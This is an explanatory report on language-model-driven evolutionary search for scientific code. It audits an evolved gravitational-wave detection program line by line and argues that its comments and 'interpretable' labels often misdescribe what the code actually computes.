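# Can scientific algorithms written by AI be trusted as explanations? Interpretability and reproducibility of machine-generated signal-processing code

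## How language models come to write scientific algorithms, and what is claimed for the results

In automated algorithm discovery, one program searches for another. The searching program scores pieces of code on a fixed task and uses the best as starting points for the next round. Since 2023, large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have increasingly written the code. Researchers have applied the technique to pure mathematics, chip design, cosmology and the analysis of experimental data. The result is ordinary source code, usually Python, from a few lines to a few hundred lines long.

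Researchers who build these systems often call the resulting programs interpretable, largely because people can read source code. They contrast the programs with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. But a scientist may be able to read a program without learning how and why it works, which matters to any laboratory that might rely on code nobody designed. *Automated Algorithmic Discovery for Scientific Computing through LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search* (Wang and Zeng, 2025) offers a good case study from gravitational-wave astronomy. It presents a detection program produced by such a search, along with the program's full code, its score and a record of the search.

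### One turn of the search loop

A search loop is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for new code, scores each result automatically and builds on the best ones. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, is a simple example, and its application to bin packing shows every step. Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears.

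Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, started with two pieces of code, an evaluator and a seed program. The evaluator is the fixed code and data that score each program. It runs a packing rule on a set of test problems and counts how many bins the rule wasted. The seed program is a working but unremarkable solution for the search to improve on. They used "best fit", an old rule that puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. They let the search change only one short function, which takes the size of the new item and the space left in each bin, and returns a priority for every bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest priority.

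In each iteration, FunSearch draws two programs from its store, favouring high scores and short code, and pastes them into a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the first line of a version 2, with no body. The language model completes this function, producing a new candidate program. The evaluator runs the program, and FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or returns something invalid. Otherwise it goes into the store with its score, where later prompts can draw on it. The published results took on the order of a million completions. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, FunSearch splits the store into separate populations, or islands. Every four hours it empties the weaker half of the islands and restarts each from a strong program on a surviving island.

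The method works even if nobody knows why a candidate program scores well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and rely on the evaluator to sort the good from the bad. Much of the human effort therefore goes into defining the problem and how programs are scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using FunSearch's successor, describes the inputs as a problem statement, an initial program and a way of scoring. It reports that the experts spent many months finding constraints and scoring schemes that would steer the search towards valid solutions.

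### From FunSearch to the systems of 2026

Computer scientists used genetic programming to evolve programs long before language models existed. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as recombining and mutating code with no knowledge of what the code computes. Somebody also has to design the permitted mutations by hand for each problem. A language model trained on human code makes edits that often resemble something a programmer might have tried. FunSearch replaced the hand-designed mutations with a language model's edits and found bin-packing rules that beat the best-fit heuristic. It also found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any previously known for this "cap set" problem.

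AlphaEvolve followed from the same company in 2025. It can modify whole codebases, whereas FunSearch changed one short function, and it uses several of Google's Gemini models. Its best-known result is the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method of multiplying matrices. Other groups soon released similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Some systems changed the search itself. In ReEvo, the language model writes short reflections on why one candidate program beat another, and MCTS-AHD arranges the candidates in a tree. Evo-MCTS, which Wang and Zeng posted in August 2025 and revised that November, combines those two ideas and applies them to noisy measurements, while most of its predecessors had worked on combinatorial puzzles with clearly defined rules.

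By 2026 the technique was in commercial use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 30% cut in one class of DNA-sequencing errors and regular use in designing the company's AI chips. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected Cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and released it generally in July 2026. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds entire machine-learning pipelines, from data preparation to prediction, and outperforms AlphaEvolve on mathematical optimisation tasks. In cosmology, *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) improved three standard algorithms, one of which reconstructs the early distribution of matter in the universe, and *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) presents a tree search for cosmology code that works much like Evo-MCTS.

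The newest systems also let the model test its own code. In AgenticEvolve, the language model works in one long conversation, writes analysis scripts, and can run up to ten experiments on a program before submitting it for a score. Peng and colleagues compared this system with an otherwise identical one without experiments, on bin packing and job scheduling. The experiments led to better programs with all three language models they tried. Evo-MCTS belongs to the earlier generation, and its models get information about how their code behaves mainly from scores and failed runs.

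### Finding gravitational waves in noise

A gravitational wave very slightly stretches and squeezes distances as it passes. The two LIGO observatories in the United States, at Hanford and Livingston, record this as strain, the fractional change in the length of their arms. The data here are two streams of strain, one per detector, each sampled 2,048 times a second. Almost all of the data is detector noise. The signals come from pairs of black holes spiralling together and last roughly 1 to 20 seconds.

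The noise is much louder at some frequencies than at others. Its power spectral density, S(f), gives the noise power at each frequency f, and analysts estimate it by cutting the data into short windows and averaging their spectra. They then whiten the data by dividing each frequency component X(f) by √S(f), which leaves the same amount of noise at every frequency, so a loud hum no longer hides signals at other frequencies. A spectrogram shows the strength of each frequency in short, overlapping windows of the whitened data. A loud enough black-hole merger appears there as a track that rises in frequency and then stops.

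The standard way to find a signal is matched filtering, which compares the data with templates, or precomputed models of the expected signal, and reports a candidate where a template fits well enough (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022, *MLGWSC-1*). No method is more sensitive when the noise is steady and Gaussian and the shape of the signal is known. But the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of templates, and a search that allowed for effects such as wobbling orbits would need millions of them. Other searches look for excess power that appears in both detectors at once, or use a neural network trained to recognise signals.

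Each of these methods produces a list of triggers, the times at which a program reports a possible signal. Each trigger has a ranking statistic, a number for how likely it is to be real. To test a search, analysts first run it on noise alone, where every trigger is false, and count the triggers above some value of the ranking statistic. That count divided by the length of the data is the false-alarm rate. They then add injections, simulated signals whose times they know, to the noise, run the search again, and count how many injections it finds above the same value.

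The sensitive distance is the radius of a sphere whose volume equals the volume in which the search would detect sources at that false-alarm rate. It can be calculated from the share of injections found. If the injections are spread evenly through a sphere of radius D and the search finds a fraction p of them, the detected volume is p times the sphere's volume, and the sensitive distance is D × p^(1/3). A search that finds one injection in eight therefore has a sensitive distance of D/2. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a modest gain in sensitive distance means a large gain in the number of events detected.

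Schäfer and colleagues ran a public challenge on these terms, with four datasets of increasing realism. The fourth uses real noise from LIGO's third observing run. On that dataset, at one false alarm a month, the best machine-learning entry reached 70% of the sensitive distance of PyCBC, an established matched-filter search. At rates above 200 a month, some machine-learning entries outperformed the traditional searches on some of the datasets. Which method performs better therefore depends in part on how many false alarms an observatory will accept.

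### What Wang and Zeng built and what they claim

Wang and Zeng wrote a deliberately plain seed program for the fourth dataset, with no information about what a merger looks like. The program whitens both streams, computes spectrograms with windows an eighth of a second long, averages the power over both detectors and all frequencies, and reports a trigger at the peaks.

The search grows a tree in which each node is a complete program and each child is a program that the language model derived from earlier ones. The language model first writes eight variants of the seed, and two further mutations bring the starting population to ten programs. To decide where to grow next, the search computes for each node

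(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + c × √( ln(N_parent + 1) / N )

and follows the highest value. Q is the node's score, which the search adjusts when its descendants do well, and N counts how often the search has visited it. The first term favours programs that have done well and the second favours neglected ones. The constant c shrinks to zero as the budget runs out, so the search ranges widely at first and later concentrates on the leaders.

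The language model writes new code in response to four kinds of prompt. Three call for combining material from several programs: a weaker and a stronger one, siblings in the tree, or a line of descent. The fourth calls for improving a single program, with the current best as a guide. In the standard setup, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code, and a second model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reflections on earlier programs that went into the prompts. The prompts also include a page of advice from Wang and Zeng, which recommends nonlinear processing, adaptive thresholds and wavelets. Average scores more than doubled with this advice. When a program crashes, finds nothing or runs too long, the model gets up to three chances to repair it. Scoring one program on seven days of data takes 10 to 20 minutes.

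Five runs produced 877 evaluations. The best program came at evaluation 486 of the most successful run, hence the name node-486 program. Its score condenses its sensitive distances at false-alarm rates between 4 and 1,000 a month into one number. Wang and Zeng set it against the seed and seven existing searches, some of which appear here:

| Program | Type | Score | Sensitive distance at 4.3 false alarms a month (megaparsecs) |
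|---|---|---|---|
| Node-486 program | Code from the search loop | 5,241 | 2,065 |
| Sage | Neural network | 4,359 | 1,672 |
| PyCBC | Matched filter | 4,070 | 1,573 |
| Coherent WaveBurst | Excess power | 3,225 | 1,303 |
| Seed program | Hand-written starting point | 926 | 158 |

The claimed gains are very large for a program that uses no templates. The margin over Sage, the best earlier method, is 20.2%. At the strictest false-alarm rate in the table, the gain in distance is a little over 23%, which would nearly double the volume an observatory can search and the number of mergers it detects.

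Wang and Zeng also report that Evo-MCTS does 59.1% better than MCTS-AHD, the tree search it builds on. That figure compares averages over at least five runs, 2,670 for Evo-MCTS and 1,678 for MCTS-AHD. The Evo-MCTS average is far below 5,241, which was the peak of one good run.

According to the abstract, the search converges on "interpretable algorithmic structures", and the paper uses "interpretable" in two senses. In the first, the program is interpretable because it consists of explicit mathematical steps, whereas a neural network has opaque parameters. In the second, the *pathways* are interpretable because the tree records which program came from which and where each technique first appeared, such as a wavelet step at node 28 and a smoothing filter at node 333. The tree shows the order in which techniques entered the code but not whether they improve detection, since a technique can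 enter early and survive every generation without contributing anything.

Wang and Zeng make more modest claims in the paper about its use in astronomy. They acknowledge that the challenge leaves out real-time processing and full estimation of a source's properties, and they present their contribution as a method of discovery, not a production-ready search. But on the project's web page, *Evo-MCTS*, they promise "a state-of-the-art gravitational wave detection algorithm" after a few iterations. The paper's description is fairer, and colleagues seem to see the work the same way. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) classifies Evo-MCTS among studies in which the analysis method is itself the object of research.

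### The case for code over neural networks

A program has advantages over a neural network regardless of how well it scores. A scientist can stop a program halfway and plot the whitened data. If one filter looks suspicious, she can replace it and rerun the evaluator without changing any other line. Researchers can probe a neural network too, but its parts are not separate steps with known mathematical definitions. Code is also easier to install. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that neural networks typically need specialised hardware, and that checking them against a design specification is notoriously hard.

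Li and colleagues also argue that supervised learning on whole cosmological simulations needs a larger volume of accurate simulations than anyone can easily produce, and that the resulting models may have millions or billions of parameters. Their evolved algorithms have only a handful, which leaves less room to fit the quirks of the training set. The algorithms still performed well when Li and colleagues changed the resolution of the simulations, which they describe as a limited test.

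The best evidence that reading such code can be useful comes from FunSearch. One of its programs built an "admissible set", an ingredient for large cap sets, from vectors with twelve coordinates. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program and noticed that it treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the set and found the corresponding symmetry, which nobody had told the search to look for. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, a far smaller space, and reached sizes that had been out of range. The first program had raised the lower bound on the quantity they were studying from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202.

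Romera-Paredes and colleagues call their programs interpretable in a modest sense, meaning that they are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. A few lines of Python easily meet that standard when the list contains more than 200,000 vectors. The comparison is harder for a detection program, because astronomers already have matched filters and know why they work.

Unlike most hand-written code, a program from a search loop also has no author who put each step there for a reason. In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first searches "purely by fitness, without requiring any understanding of the solutions it produces", and then has a language model write a paper on why the winner works. They acknowledge that the best-performing algorithm may not be the easiest to explain. The search as a whole can be just as hard to follow. *EvoMaestro* (2026)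 describes current systems as largely automated black boxes that leave experts to make sense of scores, code changes and ideas across many programs.

### Readable, interpretable and explained

Descriptions like Wang and Zeng's are common. Zhao and colleagues call their evolved mechanisms "human-interpretable", and the word "interpretable" also appears in the title of *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025), which addresses another signal-processing problem. The word can mean at least three different things, and a program may be interpretable in the first sense but not the others.

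A program is *readable* if a person can follow what each line does. For example, the last stage of Wang and Zeng's seed program takes the median of the combined power and reports a trigger at each peak that lies above the median and stands out from its surroundings by at least 30% of the median. Anyone who knows some Python can follow that, but they can't tell from the code alone how many false triggers it will produce in a month, because that depends on how often real detector noise produces such peaks.

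In the rest of this report, a program is *interpretable* if a person can correctly predict from its code how it will behave and where it will do well or badly. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) gives an example. FunSearch's rule c12, for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100, is a series of if-statements that assigns each bin a priority based on how much space the item would leave. A reader can work out from the numbers in the code that c12 takes the tightest fits first, up to 7 units of leftover space. If there are none, it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. It never chooses a bin in between, because an empty bin is always available and always ranks higher. Several of the if-statements therefore have no effect, and Herrmann and Pallez note that one could delete them.

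An *explanation* goes further by giving an account of why a method works that predicts what happens when the method or the data change. For c12, Herrmann and Pallez propose that the smallest item size is the key. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with less than 20 units left can never take another one, and c12 avoids leaving bins in that state. This policy helps only if enough items are still to come, so the advantage should vanish in short sequences. With fewer than 90 items, c12 does in fact do worse on average than best fit, the rule it was evolved to beat. The account also implies that the cut-off at 21 should change if the smallest item size changes. None of this reasoning is written in the code, where the number 20 appears only on one of the rungs that never matter.

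Herrmann and Pallez similarly hold that a scientifically interesting idea should give insight into why a method works, make sense to someone who has never seen the code, and help in designing methods for new settings.

### Why detection needs more than a score

Mathematical results can often be verified without an explanation. When FunSearch produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, a computer could check directly that no three lay in a line, which settled the result whether or not anyone understood the program. Likewise, a checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Understanding is still useful in such cases, as the story of the admissible sets shows.

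Li and colleagues write that theoretical physics has little that corresponds to a proof checker, but that one can still verify an evolved algorithm by measuring how it performs on new simulations. This is a reasonable way to run a search loop, but it is weaker verification than the cap-set check, which covers every case. The detection score covers only seven days of noise from one observing run and black holes in one range of masses, so it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will work on the next month's noise or on kinds of signal that the test didn't include. Testing on more data would make the score more reliable but still wouldn't cover every case.

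A trigger that a detection program reports in real data is even harder to assess, because there is no list of injections to check it against. Astronomers have to judge whether a black-hole merger took place from what they know about the noise, the signal and the method. With a matched filter, they can use theory to interpret a high ranking statistic and decide when to distrust it, but they have only the code and its test scores for a program produced by a search loop until somebody works out why it succeeds.

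## Reading the code against its labels

The node-486 program is about 200 lines of Python in four stages, and nearly every step has a comment naming it in plain English. The code does rather little of what these comments describe: adapting to changing noise, regularising the noise spectrum, checking that the two detectors agree, and validating each candidate with wavelets.

Python ignores comments, and the evaluator scores only the triggers that a program returns. A wrong comment therefore doesn't lower a candidate program's score, so the search loop does not select against wrong comments. Somebody has to check them by hand, working out what each labelled step computes on the data the program receives and comparing the result with the label.

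### A clean listing and the facts about the data

Wang and Zeng (2025) print the program in supplement S1.9 of the first version of their paper, *Automated Algorithmic Discovery for Gravitational-Wave Detection*, with a paragraph describing each stage. Typesetting has damaged the online listing. One comment breaks off where a percent sign should be and runs into the next line of code, which sets a variable that the program needs one line later. The quotation marks have also become curly, which Python rejects. A reader can easily repair both errors but could easily miss a lost minus sign, so an audit should begin by comparing the listing with Wang and Zeng's repository, whose address is on their project page.

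The findings below apply to the program as printed. They come from reading the code and doing arithmetic on it, not from running it, and a run could overturn any of them.

The arithmetic depends on a few facts about the input, which Schäfer and colleagues give in their account of the challenge. The data come in continuous segments of at least two hours, and the organisers removed everything below 15 Hz before distributing them. The simulated signals start at 20 Hz. Wang and Zeng fed the program whole segments, so every input is at least two hours long.

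### Settings that never change

Stage 2 estimates the noise spectrum by averaging over windows. This is Welch's method, which Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2019), in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals*, also describe for the real detectors. The comment on the length of these windows is "Adaptive window length: between 5 and 30 seconds". The line below it is:

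`win_length_sec = np.clip(n_samples / fs / 20, 5, 30)`

Here `n_samples / fs` is the segment's length in seconds, and `np.clip` limits the result to between 5 and 30. A two-hour segment gives 7,200 / 20 = 360 seconds, which `np.clip` reduces to 30. Only a segment shorter than ten minutes would give a shorter window, and the challenge has none, so the window is always 30 seconds. Wang and Zeng describe this step as "optimizing spectral estimation for varying noise conditions", but the formula depends only on the segment's length, not on its noise.

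Next the program smooths the spectrum. It moves from low frequencies to high and blends the power P at each frequency with the smoothed value before it:

smoothed(i) = α × smoothed(i − 1) + (1 − α) × P(i)

Wang and Zeng give the range of the coefficient α as 0.75 to 0.85. The code computes α as 0.8 − 0.05 × d and then clips it to that range. Because d is an average of absolute differences, it can't be negative, so α can't exceed 0.80 and never takes a value in the upper half of the range.

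The lower half is also hard to reach. α falls to 0.75 only if d is 1, meaning that the power changes by 100% from one frequency to the next. A two-hour segment contains 240 separate 30-second windows, and averaging them leaves a random scatter of roughly 6% at each frequency if the noise is steady. Neighbouring values then differ by about 7%, which makes α 0.797. It differs noticeably from 0.80 only beside sharp lines in the spectrum, such as those from the power grid.

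The third setting of this kind is lambda, a small number that the program adds to a denominator in Stage 3. The comment calls this "frequency-conditioned regularization". For each frequency, the code divides the median power across all frequencies by the power at that frequency, averages this ratio over the two detectors, and clips the average to between 0.0001 and 0.01. At a typical frequency the ratio is about 1, so lambda is clipped to 0.01. It drops below that only where the power is more than about a hundred times the median.

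Lambda has little influence in either case. For properly whitened noise, the two powers that make up the rest of the denominator add up to about 0.7 in the program's units, so adding 0.01 changes the total by 1 to 2%. At the few frequencies where lambda varies, the rest of the denominator is above 70, and lambda is less than one part in seven thousand of it.

The program still works, and it would do almost exactly the same thing with a fixed window of 30 seconds, α of 0.8 and lambda of 0.01. But adaptation to the noise can't explain its success if the settings don't adapt. The formulas behind these settings are also a risk, because they would start to vary them on different data. If a laboratory ran the program on five-minute segments, it would use 15-second windows, which were never tested in the search.

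### Names that belong to other computations

The coefficient α is supposed to depend on how stationary the noise is. Noise is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time, and real detector noise often isn't. A comment in the code calls the quantity d a "PSD stationarity measure" (PSD is the power spectral density), but d measures how jagged the spectrum is. The code computes d from the differences between neighbouring frequencies in a spectrum it has already averaged over the whole segment, and the averaging removes any change over time. A perfectly steady hum at one frequency therefore produces a large d, while noise that doubles at every frequency halfway through the segment has no systematic effect on d.

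Stage 1 has a simpler problem, which is that its filter is too short for the task its comment describes. The comment is "Remove long-term trends using a median filter for each channel", and Wang and Zeng refer to instrumental drifts and environmental variations. The filter replaces each sample with the median of the 101 samples around it, and the program subtracts the result from the data. At 2,048 samples a second, 101 samples last 49 milliseconds, and following a drift over ten seconds would take more than 20,000. The filter mainly follows fluctuations slower than about 20 Hz. The organisers had already removed those below 15 Hz, so no long-term trends were left. Subtracting the filter's output weakens a narrow band just below the frequency at which the signals start and causes some distortion above it.

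The most serious mismatch is in the whitening. *On line power spectra identification and whitening for the noise*, a paper on interferometric detectors, says whitening aims to make the data "delta-correlated", so that the noise in one sample carries no information about the noise in any other. Analysts do this by dividing each frequency component by √P.

The node-486 program does that and then divides by a further factor, a gain that the comment attributes to "Tikhonov regularization". Tikhonov regularization is a standard remedy for divisions that go wrong because the divisor is close to zero. Suppose a measurement b equals an unknown x multiplied by a known number a. The direct solution, x = b / a, explodes when a is tiny. Tikhonov's method instead minimises (ax − b)² + λx², which gives

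x = ab / (a² + λ)

The positive constant λ keeps the denominator away from zero, but it also pulls the answer slightly towards zero. The same idea works for large systems of equations, where the method adds λ to the diagonal of a matrix.

The program's gain is

g = 1 − exp(−½ × s × (P / M − 1))

where M is the median of the smoothed power over all frequencies and s is a factor between 2 and 3. The program divides each frequency component by √P × |g|. If the power at some frequency equals the median, then P / M − 1 is zero, the exponential is 1, and the gain is zero. So where Tikhonov's method would keep a denominator away from zero, this formula creates a denominator that reaches zero. The table shows the effect for s = 2, the value where the spectrum is flat.

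| Noise power relative to the median | Gain | Amplitude relative to proper whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.46 | 0.7 times |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 9.5 times |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 100 times |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 10.5 times |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 times |

The program whitens normally at loud frequencies but amplifies the data enormously where the noise is close to its median level. LIGO's noise is loud at both ends of the spectrum and quiet in the middle, so its power must cross the median on the way down and again on the way up. It also crosses the median on both sides of any tall line in the quiet region.

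The true peaks are much higher than those in the table. The program computes the gain every 1/30 Hz and interpolates linearly onto a finer grid, which has 240 steps to each original one for a two-hour segment. If the gain goes from −0.01 to +0.01 between two neighbouring computed points, at least one frequency on the finer grid has a gain so close to zero that the program amplifies it more than 20,000 times. This produces a loud, steady tone in the supposedly whitened data.

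Neither of the code's two apparent safeguards prevents this. The first clips the gain to between −8 and 8, but the formula only produces values between −3.5 and 1, so the clip never acts, and large gains weren't the danger anyway. The second adds a small constant to |g| before dividing, an approach similar to Tikhonov's. A constant of 0.1 would keep any frequency from gaining more than a factor of ten, but the code uses the smallest positive number that Python stores at full precision, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

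A later step largely prevents these tones from swamping the detection. Stage 3 divides its measurement at each frequency by the power there, and the amplified frequencies now have the most power, so they contribute almost nothing to the final statistic. They may still contaminate some neighbouring frequencies, because a strong tone leaks into adjacent frequencies when a program analyses short windows. The "regularization" therefore makes the program nearly insensitive to signals wherever the noise is close to its median level. No comment in the code mentions this, and a reader who stopped at the end of Stage 2 would have expected those frequencies to dominate the result.

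Several smaller labels also fail to match their code:

| Label in the code | What the lines compute |
|---|---|
| "Kalman-like" smoothing | Exponential smoothing with a nearly fixed coefficient. A Kalman filter works out its coefficient from the uncertainty of its own estimate and of each new measurement. |
| "Causal-like gradient" | The slope of the spectrum at each frequency, from five neighbours on either side. A causal filter uses only what came before. |
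| "Cross-detector synergy" | One number per segment, by which the program multiplies every value of the statistic. |
| "Account for window delay" | An addition of 62.5 milliseconds, half a window, to times that already refer to the middle of each window. |

Other labels are accurate. The program uses Welch's method with a 75% overlap between windows, keeps the phase when it computes its spectrograms, and takes its background level from a median.

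### A filter with little to do

To compute the factor s in the gain, the program first applies a Savitzky-Golay filter, a well-known technique that fits a low-order polynomial, here a parabola, to a sliding group of neighbouring points. It fits 11 neighbouring frequencies at a time and takes the slope of the parabola at the middle one. It then divides the absolute value of the slope by the median power and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, it doubles the output and adds 1.

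The sigmoid's input is an absolute value, which is never negative, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The sigmoid's output is therefore between 0.5 and 1, so s lies between 2 and 3 whatever the spectrum. An earlier program in the search used a constant 3.

The effect of s on the gain depends on the noise level. At ten times the median power, the gain rounds to 1.00 with either value of s. At twice the median, it is 0.63 with s = 2 and 0.78 with s = 3. The difference is largest at the quietest frequencies, where the size of the gain could rise from 1.7 to 3.5. However, s approaches 3 only if the spectrum is steep compared with the median, and the spectrum can hardly be steep where there is almost no power.

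However, Wang and Zeng name Savitzky-Golay filtering as one of the techniques behind the program's rise in score, and the candidate program in which it appeared scored 1,046 points more than its predecessor. Something in that candidate raised the score, but the code gives little reason to think it was the filter. Settling the question requires an ablation, which means replacing s with a constant and scoring the program again.

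### A validation that passes every candidate

Stage 4 turns the statistic into a list of triggers. It first computes the statistic's median over the segment and its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from that median. A peak becomes a candidate if it exceeds the median by 1.5 "robust standard deviations", or 2.22 MAD, and stands out enough from its surroundings. This threshold is lenient for noise with a bell-shaped distribution, because about one value in fifteen lies above it.

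The program then puts each candidate through a step labelled "octave-spaced dyadic wavelet validation" in the comments. A wavelet is a short ripple whose positive and negative parts cancel. To use one, a program slides it along the data and, at each position, multiplies the two point by point and adds up the products. The sum is therefore zero where the data are flat and large where there is a bump about as wide as the ripple, so a wavelet test can tell a bump from a high but level background.

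Whether the test works here depends on the definition of one function, `cwt`, in SciPy, the library of scientific routines that the program uses. Wang and Zeng specify version 1.12.0, which matters because SciPy's developers scheduled the function for removal soon afterwards. According to SciPy's documentation, the function cuts each wavelet to ten times its width or to the length of the data, whichever is shorter. The program passes it 11 values at a time, the peak and five on either side, and uses widths from 1 to 8. At width 8, the full wavelet would have 80 points, but the function keeps only the middle 11.

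The wavelet is a Ricker wavelet, also known as the Mexican hat. SciPy gives its height at a distance x from the centre, for width a, as

A × (1 − x²/a²) × exp(−x²/2a²), with A = 2 / (√(3a) × π^¼)

The middle factor turns negative only where x is greater than a. At width 8, the negative parts begin more than 8 points from the centre, but the cut leaves only 5 points on each side, so all 11 remaining values are positive. They fall from 0.31 at the centre to 0.15 at the ends and add up to 2.67. With no negative values to cancel the background, the "wavelet" has become a weighted sum.

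A candidate passes only if its largest weighted sum at any width reaches MAD × √(2 × ln 11), or 2.19 MAD. If the 11 values are near the median, the weighted sum is about 2.67 times the median. The statistic is never negative, so at least half of its values lie between zero and the median, and the MAD can't be larger than the median. It should be far smaller here. The statistic adds up contributions from 129 frequencies, whose random fluctuations mostly average out, which suggests a MAD of a few percent of the median. If the MAD is 3% of the median, the weighted sum would be about 40 times the threshold.

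Even if all ten neighbouring values were zero, the peak alone would contribute at least 0.307 × (median + 2.22 MAD), because it had to exceed the median by 2.22 MAD to become a candidate. That is more than 2.19 MAD whenever the MAD is below a fifth of the median. Under that condition, no peak with a full set of neighbours can fail, so the program could skip the validation and return the same triggers.

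The label is wrong in other ways too. "Dyadic" or "octave-spaced" scales double each time, so they would be 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the code uses every whole number from 1 to 8. According to another comment, the threshold uses the "local MAD", but the code uses the MAD of the whole segment. The whole stage is called "multi-resolution thresholding", although only the wavelets worked at more than one resolution.

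Two more conditions in this stage have little or no effect. The search requires peaks to be at least two steps apart, which is true of any two peaks, since there has to be a lower value between them. The program also rejects a peak unless it curves downwards by a tenth of a robust standard deviation, but a peak fails this test only if both of its neighbours are almost as high as it is. The height threshold and the rule that a peak must stand out from its surroundings therefore determine nearly all of the selection, and the seed program already had versions of both.

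### What the detection statistic responds to

Between the whitening and the thresholds lies the core of the program, the number that it computes for each moment and later reports as the ranking statistic. Stage 3 cuts both data streams into windows of an eighth of a second and works out the strength and phase of 129 frequencies in each window. The phase records where in its cycle a wave is. For each frequency f, the program takes the difference Δφ between the phase at Hanford and the phase at Livingston. Without the labels, the statistic is

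K × B × Σ |cos Δφ(f)| / (P₁(f) + P₂(f) + λ)

with the sum running over the frequencies. P₁ and P₂ are the median powers at that frequency in the two detectors over the whole segment, and K is the constant labelled "synergy". B is a "boost", which the program computes from the same cosines. Within a segment, then, only the phase differences vary over time.

The code calls |cos Δφ| "phase coherence", but coherence normally measures whether two signals keep a stable phase relation over many windows. Two waves that are always a quarter of a cycle apart are perfectly coherent by that definition, yet their |cos Δφ| is zero. Taking the absolute value does make sense, because the two LIGO detectors have different orientations and a gravitational wave tends to appear in them with opposite signs. The absolute value makes a difference of half a cycle count as full agreement.

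In pure noise the phase difference Δφ is random. Schäfer and colleagues shifted the Livingston data by up to four minutes so that the two streams share no noise. Over random phases, |cos Δφ| has an average of 2/π, or about 0.64, and a maximum of 1.

This design may make the program less sensitive to glitches, short bursts of noise that can be much louder than any signal and that cause problems for searches based on power. A glitch in one detector makes the data there very strong but doesn't bring its phase into line with the other detector. The program discards the strength, so the glitch has little effect on its result. The seed program averaged the power of both detectors and would have reported a trigger.

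The drawback is that the sum mostly discards the signal's strength. Once a signal is loud enough to set the phase in both detectors at a given frequency, making it ten times louder adds nothing at that frequency. The extra loudness can raise the sum only by letting the signal set the phase at frequencies where it is weaker. A matched filter's output grows in proportion to the signal, which is why a very high value is such strong evidence. Here the sum can rise only from 0.64 of its maximum to the maximum.

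The second stage also has less influence than its length suggests. Whitening divides each frequency component by a positive number, which leaves the phase unchanged, so whitening can affect the statistic only through the weights 1 / (P₁ + P₂ + λ) and the balance of finer frequencies within each of the 129 bands.

The boost makes matters worse for real signals. Wang and Zeng write that it "enhances signal discrimination", and its formula is

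B = (1 + 0.1c) × (1 + tanh(5c))

where c measures how sharply |cos Δφ| varies from one frequency to the next. Random phases vary a great deal. For them c comes to about 0.15 and B to about 1.66. If the detectors agreed perfectly at all frequencies, |cos Δφ| would be 1 throughout, c would be zero and B would be 1. In noise, the sum and the boost multiply to 0.64 × 1.66, or 1.06, and in perfect agreement to exactly 1. The statistic would be about 5% *lower* for perfect agreement than for average noise.

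The balance is a little better for actual signals, which occupy only part of the spectrum. If a signal aligned the phases at two-fifths of the frequencies and all frequencies had equal weight, the statistic would rise by about 6%. Random scatter over 129 frequencies is about 4%, so thousands of moments in a two-hour segment would reach a 6% rise by chance.

Even this assumes that the wave reaches both detectors at once. Gravitational waves can take up to 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, and the program compares the same instant in both streams without correcting for the delay. A delay shifts the phase difference by an amount proportional to the frequency. With a delay of 5 milliseconds, |cos Δφ| goes from 1 to 0 and back every 100 Hz, so its average over a broad band is about 0.64 again, as in noise. For sources spread evenly over the sky, the delay is below one millisecond in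 only about 10% of cases. PyCBC, the matched-filter search in the same benchmark, uses the arrival times, amplitudes and phases at the two sites to check whether a candidate could have come from the sky.

Comparing triggers from different segments is also a problem. The program sets its threshold separately for each segment but reports the raw value of the statistic, whose constant K and weights depend on the shape of that segment's noise spectrum. The statistic varies by only a few percent in noise, so if one segment's constants were 20% larger than its neighbour's, nearly all of its triggers would rank above nearly all of the neighbour's, whether or not either segment contained a signal.

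Someone who had only the code would therefore predict a poor detector, yet this program scores 20% higher on the benchmark than the best alternative. Either this reading of the code misses something important, or the score reflects more than the ability to tell signals from noise. The second possibility is worth checking because the evaluator also uses the timing tolerance that the program supplies. A person can follow every line of this program, but nobody has yet been able to predict its performance from the code, so its readability has not made it interpretable.

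### How to audit another program

The same checks work on any program produced by a search loop, and most need only a calculator and a description of the data.

- Convert every count of samples or frequency steps into seconds or hertz. Check also that any two quantities the code adds or compares have the same units, and that any quantity it puts through a function such as a sigmoid has none. The slope that goes into the sigmoid here is in units of 1/Hz, so its effect would change if someone measured frequency in kilohertz.
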